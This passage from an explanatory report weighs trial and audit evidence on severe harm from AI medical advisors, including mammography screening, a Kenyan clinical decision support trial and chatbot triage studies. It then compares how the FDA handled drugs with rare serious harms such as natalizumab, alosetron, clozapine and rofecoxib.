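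The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening*. Some grow after the mammogram, while others are visible on it but the readers miss them. The non-inferiority margin was a 20% relative increase in this rate.

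The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI was non-inferior. It also helped radiologists find more of the cancers (80.5% sensitivity, against 73.8%) without increasing false alarms. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that AI support lets radiologists raise sensitivity "safely and efficiently" (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*).

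The evidence is good, but the result was close to the margin. An upper limit of 1.18 means that the AI could still cause about 300 extra interval cancers per million women screened. The AI passed because it did better than the comparison group in this sample. If both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33 and the trial would have been inconclusive. By the formula above, a trial at that rate needs about 300,000 women per group to have 90% power to rule out a 20% increase. With MASAI's roughly 53,000 per group, an AI exactly as good as the radiologists had only about a one-in-four chance of passing.

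Every interval cancer is a serious failure of screening, but some are much more dangerous than others. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 89 in the comparison group, of which 38 and 48 were larger than two centimeters or more advanced. These figures favor the AI, but the researchers present them only as descriptions. For the larger or more advanced tumors, the ratio is 0.79, with an interval from about 0.52 to 1.21, so this comparison alone would have narrowly missed the 20% margin. The trial's main outcome also does not measure deaths from breast cancer, which can take many years to occur.

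At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result says little about an AI that advises patients directly.

### Trials of other medical AI

Trials can measure death directly when the patients are sick enough. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of trials, describes one with 15,965 hospital patients. An AI read their electrocardiograms and warned doctors about patients it classed as at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Most of the benefit was among the high-risk patients.

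This trial was designed to show that the AI was better, and because it succeeded, nobody had to decide how many extra deaths would be acceptable. But it measured only the net effect on deaths. If the warnings saved 70 patients and led to harmful treatment that killed 10 others, the trial would have recorded 60 fewer deaths. A non-inferiority trial has the same limitation, so researchers need to review individual cases to find out whether the advice caused any deaths.

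There is less evidence about language models. In a commentary on a trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist, Basu (2026) wrote that most evaluations of these models are simulations and that trials in live care are scarce and narrow. Even *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a large trial in Kenya, had only about 4,700 patients per group, little more than half the number needed to rule out an increase in the rate of a harm from 1% to 1.5%.

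## What have trials and audits of AI advisors in use found?

Trials and audits of AI advisors in real use have found almost no severe harm traceable to the advice, but they were too small or too short to rule out rare harm. The best evidence is about a tool that advises clinicians in Nairobi. Evidence about chatbots that people use without a clinician is much weaker. One of the most alarming figures depends heavily on how researchers scored the chatbots' answers.

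### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomized trial in 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, operates in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, treat the patients. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each patient's record as the officer fills it in. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a possible danger. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but don't have to follow it. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its scope.

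The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool, and analyzed 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures.

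Officers with the AI tool wrote better notes. The odds that reviewers would rate a recorded diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

The AI made little, if any, difference to patients' health. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 8% higher with the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23% lower with the AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because that interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial didn't establish a benefit.

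### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The researchers randomized officers instead of patients, so some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the AI | Failures without the AI |
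|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic Y | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate in each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of its patients attend clinic X, where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

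Something similar probably happened in Kenya, so the adjusted figure is more trustworthy than the raw one. The estimated effect favored the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

The adjustment also affects how much harm the trial can rule out. The adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, whereas the upper end would be about seven more using the raw counts. An approver who cites this trial as evidence that the AI doesn't increase treatment failure is therefore relying on the statistical model as well as the data.

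### Did the trial show that the tool was safe?

The paper's abstract concludes that the AI's assistance "was safe", and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* uses the same word. The trial's numbers, however, support the more cautious statement in the paper's discussion, where the researchers write that the trial could not detect rare severe events and that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence".

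Reviewers examined 33 serious events across the clinics (27 hospitalizations and six deaths) and attributed none of them to the AI. By the rule of three, with zero related events among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560. That limit assumes the reviewers would have recognized a related event, which is hard when the AI's mistake is leaving something out.

Comparing all deaths and hospitalizations avoids having to decide what caused each one. There were 14 with the AI and 17 without it, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The AI could therefore have done anything from cutting these events by about two-thirds to nearly doubling them. A near doubling would mean more than three extra deaths or hospitalizations per 1,000 patients, and Penda's clinics see over 1,000 patients a day. The University of Birmingham says detecting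 modest effects on such outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients.

Several features of the trial add to the uncertainty:

- The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group. A few unrecorded deaths or hospitalizations among the 61 would noticeably change a count of 14.
- Patients who needed immediate emergency care did not take part, and two weeks is too short to reveal harms such as a missed cancer.
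- A software error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI, and officers in the same clinic could share what they had learned from it. Both would make the groups look more alike, which could hide harm as well as a benefit.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. The last two groups make up 4.2% of the total.

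This review covered only cases in which the AI had raised an alarm, so it couldn't measure how often the AI showed green when an officer was making a dangerous mistake. One result may be a sign of omissions. Officers with the AI classed 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% without it, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that the AI had identified some of these patients as already diabetic, which is plausible but unproven.

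### The audit of an earlier version

Many of the same researchers had already audited an earlier version of AI Consult at the same clinics. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). The most common problem was recommending an inappropriate drug, followed by failing to mention a critical alternative diagnosis.

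This seems at first to conflict with a trial that found no harm from the AI. The table shows how much the answer depends on what reviewers counted.

| What reviewers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **2024 audit, 1,469 consultations** | | |
| Any actively harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Recommendation raising a major safety concern | 37 | 2.5% |
| Harmful advice the officer adopted at least partly | 67 | 4.6% |
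| Patients known to have come to harm as a result | 0 | 0% |
| **2025 trial** | | |
| Unsafe or inappropriate advice, among 1,000 red-alert outputs | 42 | 4.2% |
| Serious events attributed to the AI, among 4,693 patients | 0 | 0% |

The earlier version ran only when an officer clicked a button, and the audit covered its longest type of answer, several paragraphs of feedback. The trial's version ran automatically and gave shorter warnings, which have less room for a bad suggestion. Both versions used GPT-4o, so the difference in results may be due more to the tool's design than to the model.

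The percentages also have different denominators. The audit's is the number of consultations, while the trial review's is the number of outputs with red alerts. In an earlier study at Penda, 35% to 45% of visits had red alerts. If 35% of visits in the trial had one, about 1.5% of visits would have had an unsafe or inappropriate red alert. That is well below 7.8%, but it leaves out bad advice in yellow alerts.

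Most bad advice also causes no harm. Officers ignored the harmful recommendation in 48 of the 115 cases, and many patients in primary care recover whatever the treatment. Officers followed the advice in the other 67 cases, and no harm was found. This is weak reassurance, because up to 4.5% of such cases could still lead to harm.

Officers did not reliably separate good advice from harmful advice. They adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 58% of the cases where it appeared, yet the AI led them to change their notes in only 38% of all consultations. In the trial, the panel disagreed with how officers responded to 716 of the 1,000 red alerts. Since the panel considered most of the advice sound, the officers' usual mistake was probably to ignore good advice.

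Before the AI gave advice, the officers' notes already contained a severe or life-threatening risk in 137 of the 1,469 consultations (9%). The AI's advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 consultations, while officers adopted harmful advice in 67. These counts favor the AI, but the balance could change if the 67 errors were more dangerous than the risks it reduced or removed.

A much smaller check had missed the problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team graded 99 answers from the earlier version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of answers contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The team was judging its employer's product. It also gave each answer a single overall score, so a mostly good answer with one dangerous suggestion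 could have passed.

Korom and colleagues' main study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without the newer version of the AI. Physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI. No patient safety report described a case in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm, but people file such reports only when they notice a problem. The difference in how patients said they felt was small enough to be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the study did not have the later trial's randomized design.

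### Do better notes mean better care?

A study in Nigeria gives a reason to doubt that better notes mean safer care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model at two clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a treatment plan, and revised it after reading the model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the model's advice never affected care. The physician then compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which the model had influenced.

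Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans revised with the model's help, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were also mixed. After feedback, health workers ordered fewer tests that would have come back negative for malaria, but more that would have come back negative for anemia and urinary infections. They didn't detect significantly more disease.

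Abaluck and colleagues argue that someone reading the notes afterwards can't account for what the health worker missed or never wrote down. A language model can make a plan thorough and consistent with the recorded symptoms even if the most important symptom isn't recorded. The Kenyan reviewers also graded notes, so they had the same limitation, which may partly explain why notes improved there while outcomes hardly changed.

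The Nigerian health workers, like the Kenyan officers, did little to filter the advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. They chose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Approvers therefore can't assume that a clinician will stop most bad advice.

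### Trials with patients and the public

Without a clinician, the user has to decide what to tell the chatbot and whether to believe the answer. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and what to do. One scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another described a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Some participants used a chatbot, and others used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

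People using chatbots identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. They did no better than the comparison group, even though the same models performed well when tested without human users. Participants often didn't know what information to give the chatbot and struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones in the same answer.

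This is strong evidence that a model's own test score can overstate how much it helps the public. The chatbot users did no better than the others, but they weren't shown to do worse, so the evidence of danger is weaker. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might ask more questions. The share of right decisions doesn't show how dangerous the wrong ones were.

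Trials with real patients have so far included strong safeguards. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE system before an appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though with so few patients the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and the supervising physician corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. It shows that supervised use is feasible but provides little evidence about unsupervised use.

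Researchers have run much larger studies in Google's health apps. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. Clinicians rated two specialized chatbots about as medically safe as a plainer one. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of an AI symptom assessment. Both studies randomized people between chatbots, so neither comparison shows whether using a chatbot is safer than not using one.

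### How often does ChatGPT Health miss emergencies?

In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January. They wrote 60 scenarios and varied details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance, collecting 960 answers. In more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than physicians considered necessary, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). It recommended overly urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

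The 51.6% failure rate for emergencies comes from 33 of 64 answers to only four scenarios. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that two scenarios described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The asthma scenarios produced 28 of the 33 failures. In most of these cases, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department immediately.

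Mount Sinai's researchers had also told the chatbot to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. According to the Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people don't normally use the product this way, because it is designed for follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format matters by giving the same four emergencies to six other leading models.

| Wording of the scenario | Under-triage when the model chose a letter | Under-triage when it answered freely |
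|---|---|---|
| Original test wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Free answers looked worse here, although OpenAI's objection would suggest they should look safer. When the models answered the rewritten scenarios freely, the AI judges put every apparent failure in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to get care the same day, and to go to an emergency department if a glucose reading was high or symptoms worsened, but the judges had to reduce that advice to one of the four categories. In a separate experiment with a different asthma scenario, free answers did look safer. Three models recommended emergency care every time when they answered freely, but chose the emergency option in at most 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter.

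The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team disputed that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. But the replication doesn't show that the product is safe, because it used the same few cases and did not test ChatGPT Health itself. In the original study, five of the 32 answers about diabetic ketoacidosis also recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, which is harder to attribute to disagreement over the asthma case.

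Mount Sinai's researchers reported another failure that the replication did not address. ChatGPT Health is supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but its alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

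The estimates are uncertain because the conversations are rare and hard to identify. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the totals substantially.

These figures count people in distress who use ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Some would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have sought help because of its answers. To estimate harm, an approver would also need to know how often ChatGPT gives bad answers and what happens to the people who receive them.

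OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm in actual use by an estimated 65%. Without the starting rate, we can't tell how many bad answers remain. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But if 1.2 million people each received one answer a week, even a 1% failure rate would mean 12,000 bad answers a week.

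Counting suicides among users also wouldn't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year. Among 800 million users, that would be about 1,500 deaths a week even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it caused or prevented 15 deaths a week, the total would change by only 1%, too little for anyone to detect the effect from the total alone.

A comparison group makes it easier to tell whether an AI advisor causes severe harm. In the Kenyan trial, the 14 deaths and hospitalizations in the AI group might have looked alarming without the 17 in the other group. No comparable trial tracks suicide or hospitalization among people who use general chatbots.

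### What case reports and lawsuits can show

Without such a trial, much of the evidence about severe harm to chatbot users comes from individual cases. Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT's reassurance delayed his treatment for a blood clot. The Australian Psychological Society describes a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life.

A well-documented case can show that a particular kind of harm is possible and how it happened. Chatbots often leave a complete transcript, which most human advisors don't, so an investigator can see what the user disclosed, what the chatbot recommended and whether the user acted on it. If the transcript shows that the chatbot recommended a toxic dose, and the user took it and fell ill within hours, that one case is strong evidence that the advice caused the illness. The developer can then test whether the same question still produces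 the same advice, without waiting for more people to be hurt.

It is harder to establish that an AI's advice caused harm when the person was already ill or suicidal. The advice may have made a bad outcome more likely without being the only cause, and nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. A transcript can show that ChatGPT failed to suggest seeing a doctor, but not that the user would have seen one if it had.

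Reported cases also can't show how common a harm is. Ten reported deaths could be all the deaths that occurred or ten of a thousand, and the number of people the product helped is usually unknown. Publicity can increase the number of reported cases even if the product hasn't changed. Omissions are especially likely to go unreported, because a family may never learn that a relative asked a chatbot about chest pain and was reassured.

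A lawsuit is another reason to investigate and may force a company to hand over records that researchers can't get. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and lawyers choose the cases they expect to win. A settlement may also end the dispute before anyone establishes what happened.

Studies of chatbot errors can measure how often a chatbot is wrong without showing that anyone was hurt. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites a study in which evaluators judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers correct. That study did not measure how often people were misdiagnosed or treated late. An approver who multiplied its error rate by the number of ChatGPT users would greatly overstate the number of people harmed.

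## How have drug regulators handled medicines that badly harm a few patients?

Drug regulators often allow the sale of medicines that kill or disable a few of the people who take them. Their decisions depend on how ill the patients are, what other treatments exist and whether doctors can reduce the risk. When a drug is too dangerous for general use, a regulator can limit it to the patients who need it most instead of banning it.

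### The FDA's benefit-risk framework

US law requires a drug to be safe and effective. Because every drug can cause harm, "safe" means that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). The agency's reviewers consider four subjects:

- **The condition:** how serious the disease is and how it affects patients' lives.
- **Existing treatments:** how well they work, how safe they are and whom they fail to help.
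- **Benefit:** how much the drug helps, which patients it helps most and how strong the evidence is.
- **Risk and its management:** how severe and how frequent the harms are, whether they are reversible, and whether doctors can predict or prevent them.

For each subject, reviewers write down the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. Finally, they judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

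The framework has no formula for reaching that conclusion, which the FDA calls "a qualitative, subjective judgment". Drug companies may submit calculations that combine benefits and risks, including surveys of the trade-offs patients would accept. These can inform the decision but don't determine it.

Regulators rely on judgement partly because the same rate of harm can be acceptable for one drug and not for another. A 1-in-1,000 risk of death may be worth taking for a drug that treats an otherwise untreatable cancer, but not for one that relieves hay fever. The FDA is also less tolerant of serious risks in preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy. A formula could account for these differences, but somebody would still have to choose the weights. The rate of a rare harm is also often very uncertain at approval, so a precise total from a formula could be misleading.

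The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily check such a judgement. Two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite decisions, and neither would have to say how many deaths the benefit would justify. The written reasons at least let a reader see whether the reviewers disagree about the facts or about what matters.

The FDA lists circumstances that can justify approving a drug with serious risks. For example, the drug may help patients whom other treatments have failed, or doctors may be able to identify a group for whom the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. It also helps if patients can tell early whether the drug is working, because those who don't benefit can stop before they are harmed. Reviewers consider whether the patients most at risk from the drug also benefit most, since excluding them would then remove much of the benefit.

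The FDA considers patients' wishes, but it would refuse a drug that some patients wanted if the drug did more harm than good overall, most patients would gain little, and nobody could tell in advance who would gain more.

### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. In the main placebo-controlled trial, 17% of patients on natalizumab had a lasting increase in disability within two years, compared with 29% on placebo. Studies found it about twice as effective as the available drugs at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*.

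The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004, and its makers withdrew it the following February. Three patients in its trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a serious viral infection of the brain, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*. Two of them died. The Hospitalist reports that two of the cases were among 1,869 patients with multiple sclerosis and the third was among 1,043 with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, which is about 1 case in 970 patients overall. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly have been from 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 330.

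An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring the drug back, and the agency agreed in June but limited natalizumab to people with relapsing multiple sclerosis who had not done well on other treatments or could not tolerate them. Patients were not to combine it with other drugs that alter the immune system, because the FDA didn't know how the combination would affect the risk. Doctors, infusion centers and patients all had to enroll in a program called TOUCH, which checked patients regularly for signs of infection.

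In *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation from the FDA's neurology division, Katz credits the TOUCH program with supplying up-to-date figures on how often PML occurred, which let the agency update its warnings quickly. But counting infections doesn't by itself prevent them, and the presentation ends with the question "Does it really help?"

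Further experience eventually helped doctors choose patients for the drug. By 2012 they could test for antibodies to the virus that causes PML. Patients without antibodies had a PML risk of roughly 1 in 10,000. The risk was about 1 in 90 for patients who had antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. The original estimate of about 1 in 1,000 was an average across patients whose risks differed about a hundredfold. A permanent ban would have denied the drug to many people who could take it fairly safely.

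### Alosetron

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome in women whose main symptom is diarrhea. The syndrome can be disabling but isn't fatal. According to *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a publication critical of the drug, only 12% to 15% of patients in trials benefited. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* reports that about 2 in 1,000 women developed ischemic colitis, bowel damage caused by reduced blood flow, within three months, and 3 in 1,000 within six months. If both sources are right, treating 1,000 women for three months would help 120 to 150 and cause ischemic colitis in about two.

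The FDA approved alosetron (Lotronex) in February 2000. Some trial patients had developed ischemic colitis and constipation, but the worst consequences of these conditions appeared only after many more people had taken the drug. By November, the agency had received 70 reports of ischemic colitis, severe bowel obstruction or rupture, and death. Woodcock (2000), then head of the FDA's drug center, wrote in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that the agency had offered to let sales continue under restrictions. The manufacturer chose to withdraw the drug. A regulator can therefore offer restricted approval, but it can't make a company sell the product on those terms.

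Thousands of patients protested alosetron's withdrawal, many saying that nothing else had worked for them. In June 2002, it became the first drug that the FDA allowed back on the market after a withdrawal over safety, according to California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market*. By then the agency knew of 84 cases of ischemic colitis and 113 cases of serious complications from constipation, with two deaths in each group. It restricted the drug to women with severe symptoms that conventional treatment had not relieved. FDA (2002) estimated that less than 5% of irritable bowel syndrome cases are severe.

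These limits did not make the drug less likely to cause colitis. In a later analysis of women who started alosetron between 2016 and 2020, the rate of ischemic colitis was consistent with the label, according to FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*. But fewer people faced the risk, and those who still took the drug had more to gain from it. A woman who can't leave home for fear of incontinence may reasonably accept a 3-in-1,000 risk that would make no sense for someone with occasional cramps.

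The protests show that some patients will knowingly accept a risk that a regulator considers too high. But they are a poor guide to what a new patient should do, because women who had already taken alosetron knew whether it worked for them, while a new patient had perhaps a one-in-seven chance of benefiting. People the drug had helped were also more likely to ask for its return than people it had injured.

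In 2016 the FDA relaxed the restrictions by making the training for doctors voluntary and dropping the sticker that pharmacists had required on each prescription. Reports of harm remained stable. In 2023 the FDA decided that the remaining special requirements were no longer necessary, partly because surveyed doctors and patients understood the risks. Few people had used the drug since its return, so the stable reports are weaker evidence about what would happen if many people used it again.

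### Clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. In the trial that supported its US approval, 30% of patients responded within six weeks, compared with 4% on another antipsychotic, according to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024). That is about one extra response for every four patients treated. A second trial compared clozapine with olanzapine in 956 patients at high risk of suicide. Over two years, 24% of the clozapine group attempted suicide or were hospitalized for imminent suicide risk, compared with 32% of the olanzapine group.

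Clozapine can also cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous fall in the white blood cells that fight infection. When the FDA approved the drug in 1989, it estimated that 1.3% of patients would develop this within a year. Of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. Multiplying the two figures gives about one death per 220 patients in the first year.

The FDA approved clozapine on the condition that patients had a weekly blood test, without which they could not get more of the drug. By August 1997, only 3% of 585 reported cases of neutropenia had been fatal. At the original rate of neutropenia, that fatality rate would mean about one death per 2,600 patients.

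That comparison probably overstates how many lives the tests saved. Weekly testing finds cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which lowers the share that are fatal even if the number of deaths doesn't change. Doctors also got better at treating the infections. But the blood tests very likely still prevented many deaths, since the decline was more than tenfold and a test can reveal a falling count before an infection starts.

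The program also made clozapine harder to get. About 148,000 Americans received it from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, although an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million have schizophrenia that resists other treatment. The blood-test program was only one reason for this gap, since clozapine can also cause seizures, heart inflammation and bowel obstruction. In 2015, when the FDA combined six manufacturers' programs into one, technical failures cut off some patients' supply. The manufacturers estimated in 2016 that strictly requiring a current test result in the system would have denied clozapine to 52% of patients, though many of them may have had the test without anyone entering the result. Because interrupting treatment can bring psychosis back, the FDA chose not to enforce some of its rules.

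In a correction to its briefing document, FDA (2024) reported that exceptions had allowed 64,208 patients to get clozapine without meeting all the program's conditions.

This partial enforcement gave the FDA some evidence about the effects of less strict testing. In two studies, new patients had a median of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month during the first six months, rather than the recommended one a week, yet the agency found very few deaths. In a study of 6,488 patients treated by the Department of Veterans Affairs, about 0.4% developed severe neutropenia in the first year. Two patients died of it during their first course of treatment, or about 1 in 3,200.

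In November 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the clozapine program's reporting and education requirements were no longer needed for safe use, according to Healio (2024). In February 2025, the agency stopped expecting people to take part, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025), and it formally ended the program that June. Doctors should still order the same blood tests, but pharmacists no longer need to see the results before supplying the drug.

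The FDA still considers severe neutropenia a potentially fatal risk of clozapine, but says that doctors now understand it better and that ending the program should improve access (FDA, 2025). This seems reasonable for a drug that so many eligible patients never receive. The evidence has an important gap, though, because the studies covered years when the program still existed, even if it was poorly enforced, and the veterans' health system may monitor its patients unusually well. Testing could decline further now that nobody has to report the results.

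### Why a common harm is harder to detect

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. In a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach or bowel events per 100 patients per year, compared with 4.5 for those on naproxen, an older painkiller. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

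The manufacturer, Merck, suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was protective or Merck's drug was harmful.

A placebo-controlled trial designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps largely settled the matter in 2004. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. After at least another year of follow-up, the counts were 76 and 46, according to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*.

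Rofecoxib caused about seven extra clotting events per 1,000 patients each year, several times the rate of PML with natalizumab. The clotting risk took much longer to establish because heart attacks and strokes are common anyway. Three extra events in the polyp trial would have raised the placebo group's count from 26 to 29, which could easily happen by chance. Three PML cases among fewer than 3,000 patients were alarming because people with multiple sclerosis almost never got PML before natalizumab.

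RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, prevented most cases of the severe diarrhea that the virus causes in infants. But it also caused an even rarer harm, intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Before approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed this condition, compared with 1 of about 4,600 others. Chance could explain a difference that small, and the FDA approved the vaccine in August 1998.

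By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception to the national monitoring system. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies put the risk at about 1 extra case per 10,000 infants. Unvaccinated infants also get intussusception, but these cases were concentrated in the two weeks after a dose, which helped investigators recognize the pattern.

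The table compares how often the four withdrawn products caused harm with how long each was on the US market. It omits clozapine because doctors knew of its main danger before the FDA approved it.

| Product and harm | Extra cases per 1,000 people | How common the harm is otherwise | Time on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natalizumab: brain infection | About 1 | Almost unknown in these patients | 3 months |
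| Alosetron: ischemic colitis | About 2 in three months | Rare | 9 months |
| RotaShield: bowel obstruction | About 0.1 | Uncommon | 11 months until doctors stopped using it |
| Rofecoxib: heart attacks and other clots | About 7 a year | About 8 per 1,000 a year | More than 5 years |

Much of the severe harm from AI advice will probably be as hard to detect as the harm from rofecoxib. A heart attack that follows false reassurance from a chatbot looks like any other heart attack, so an approver shouldn't assume that doctors will notice and report the harm.

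### Very large vaccine trials

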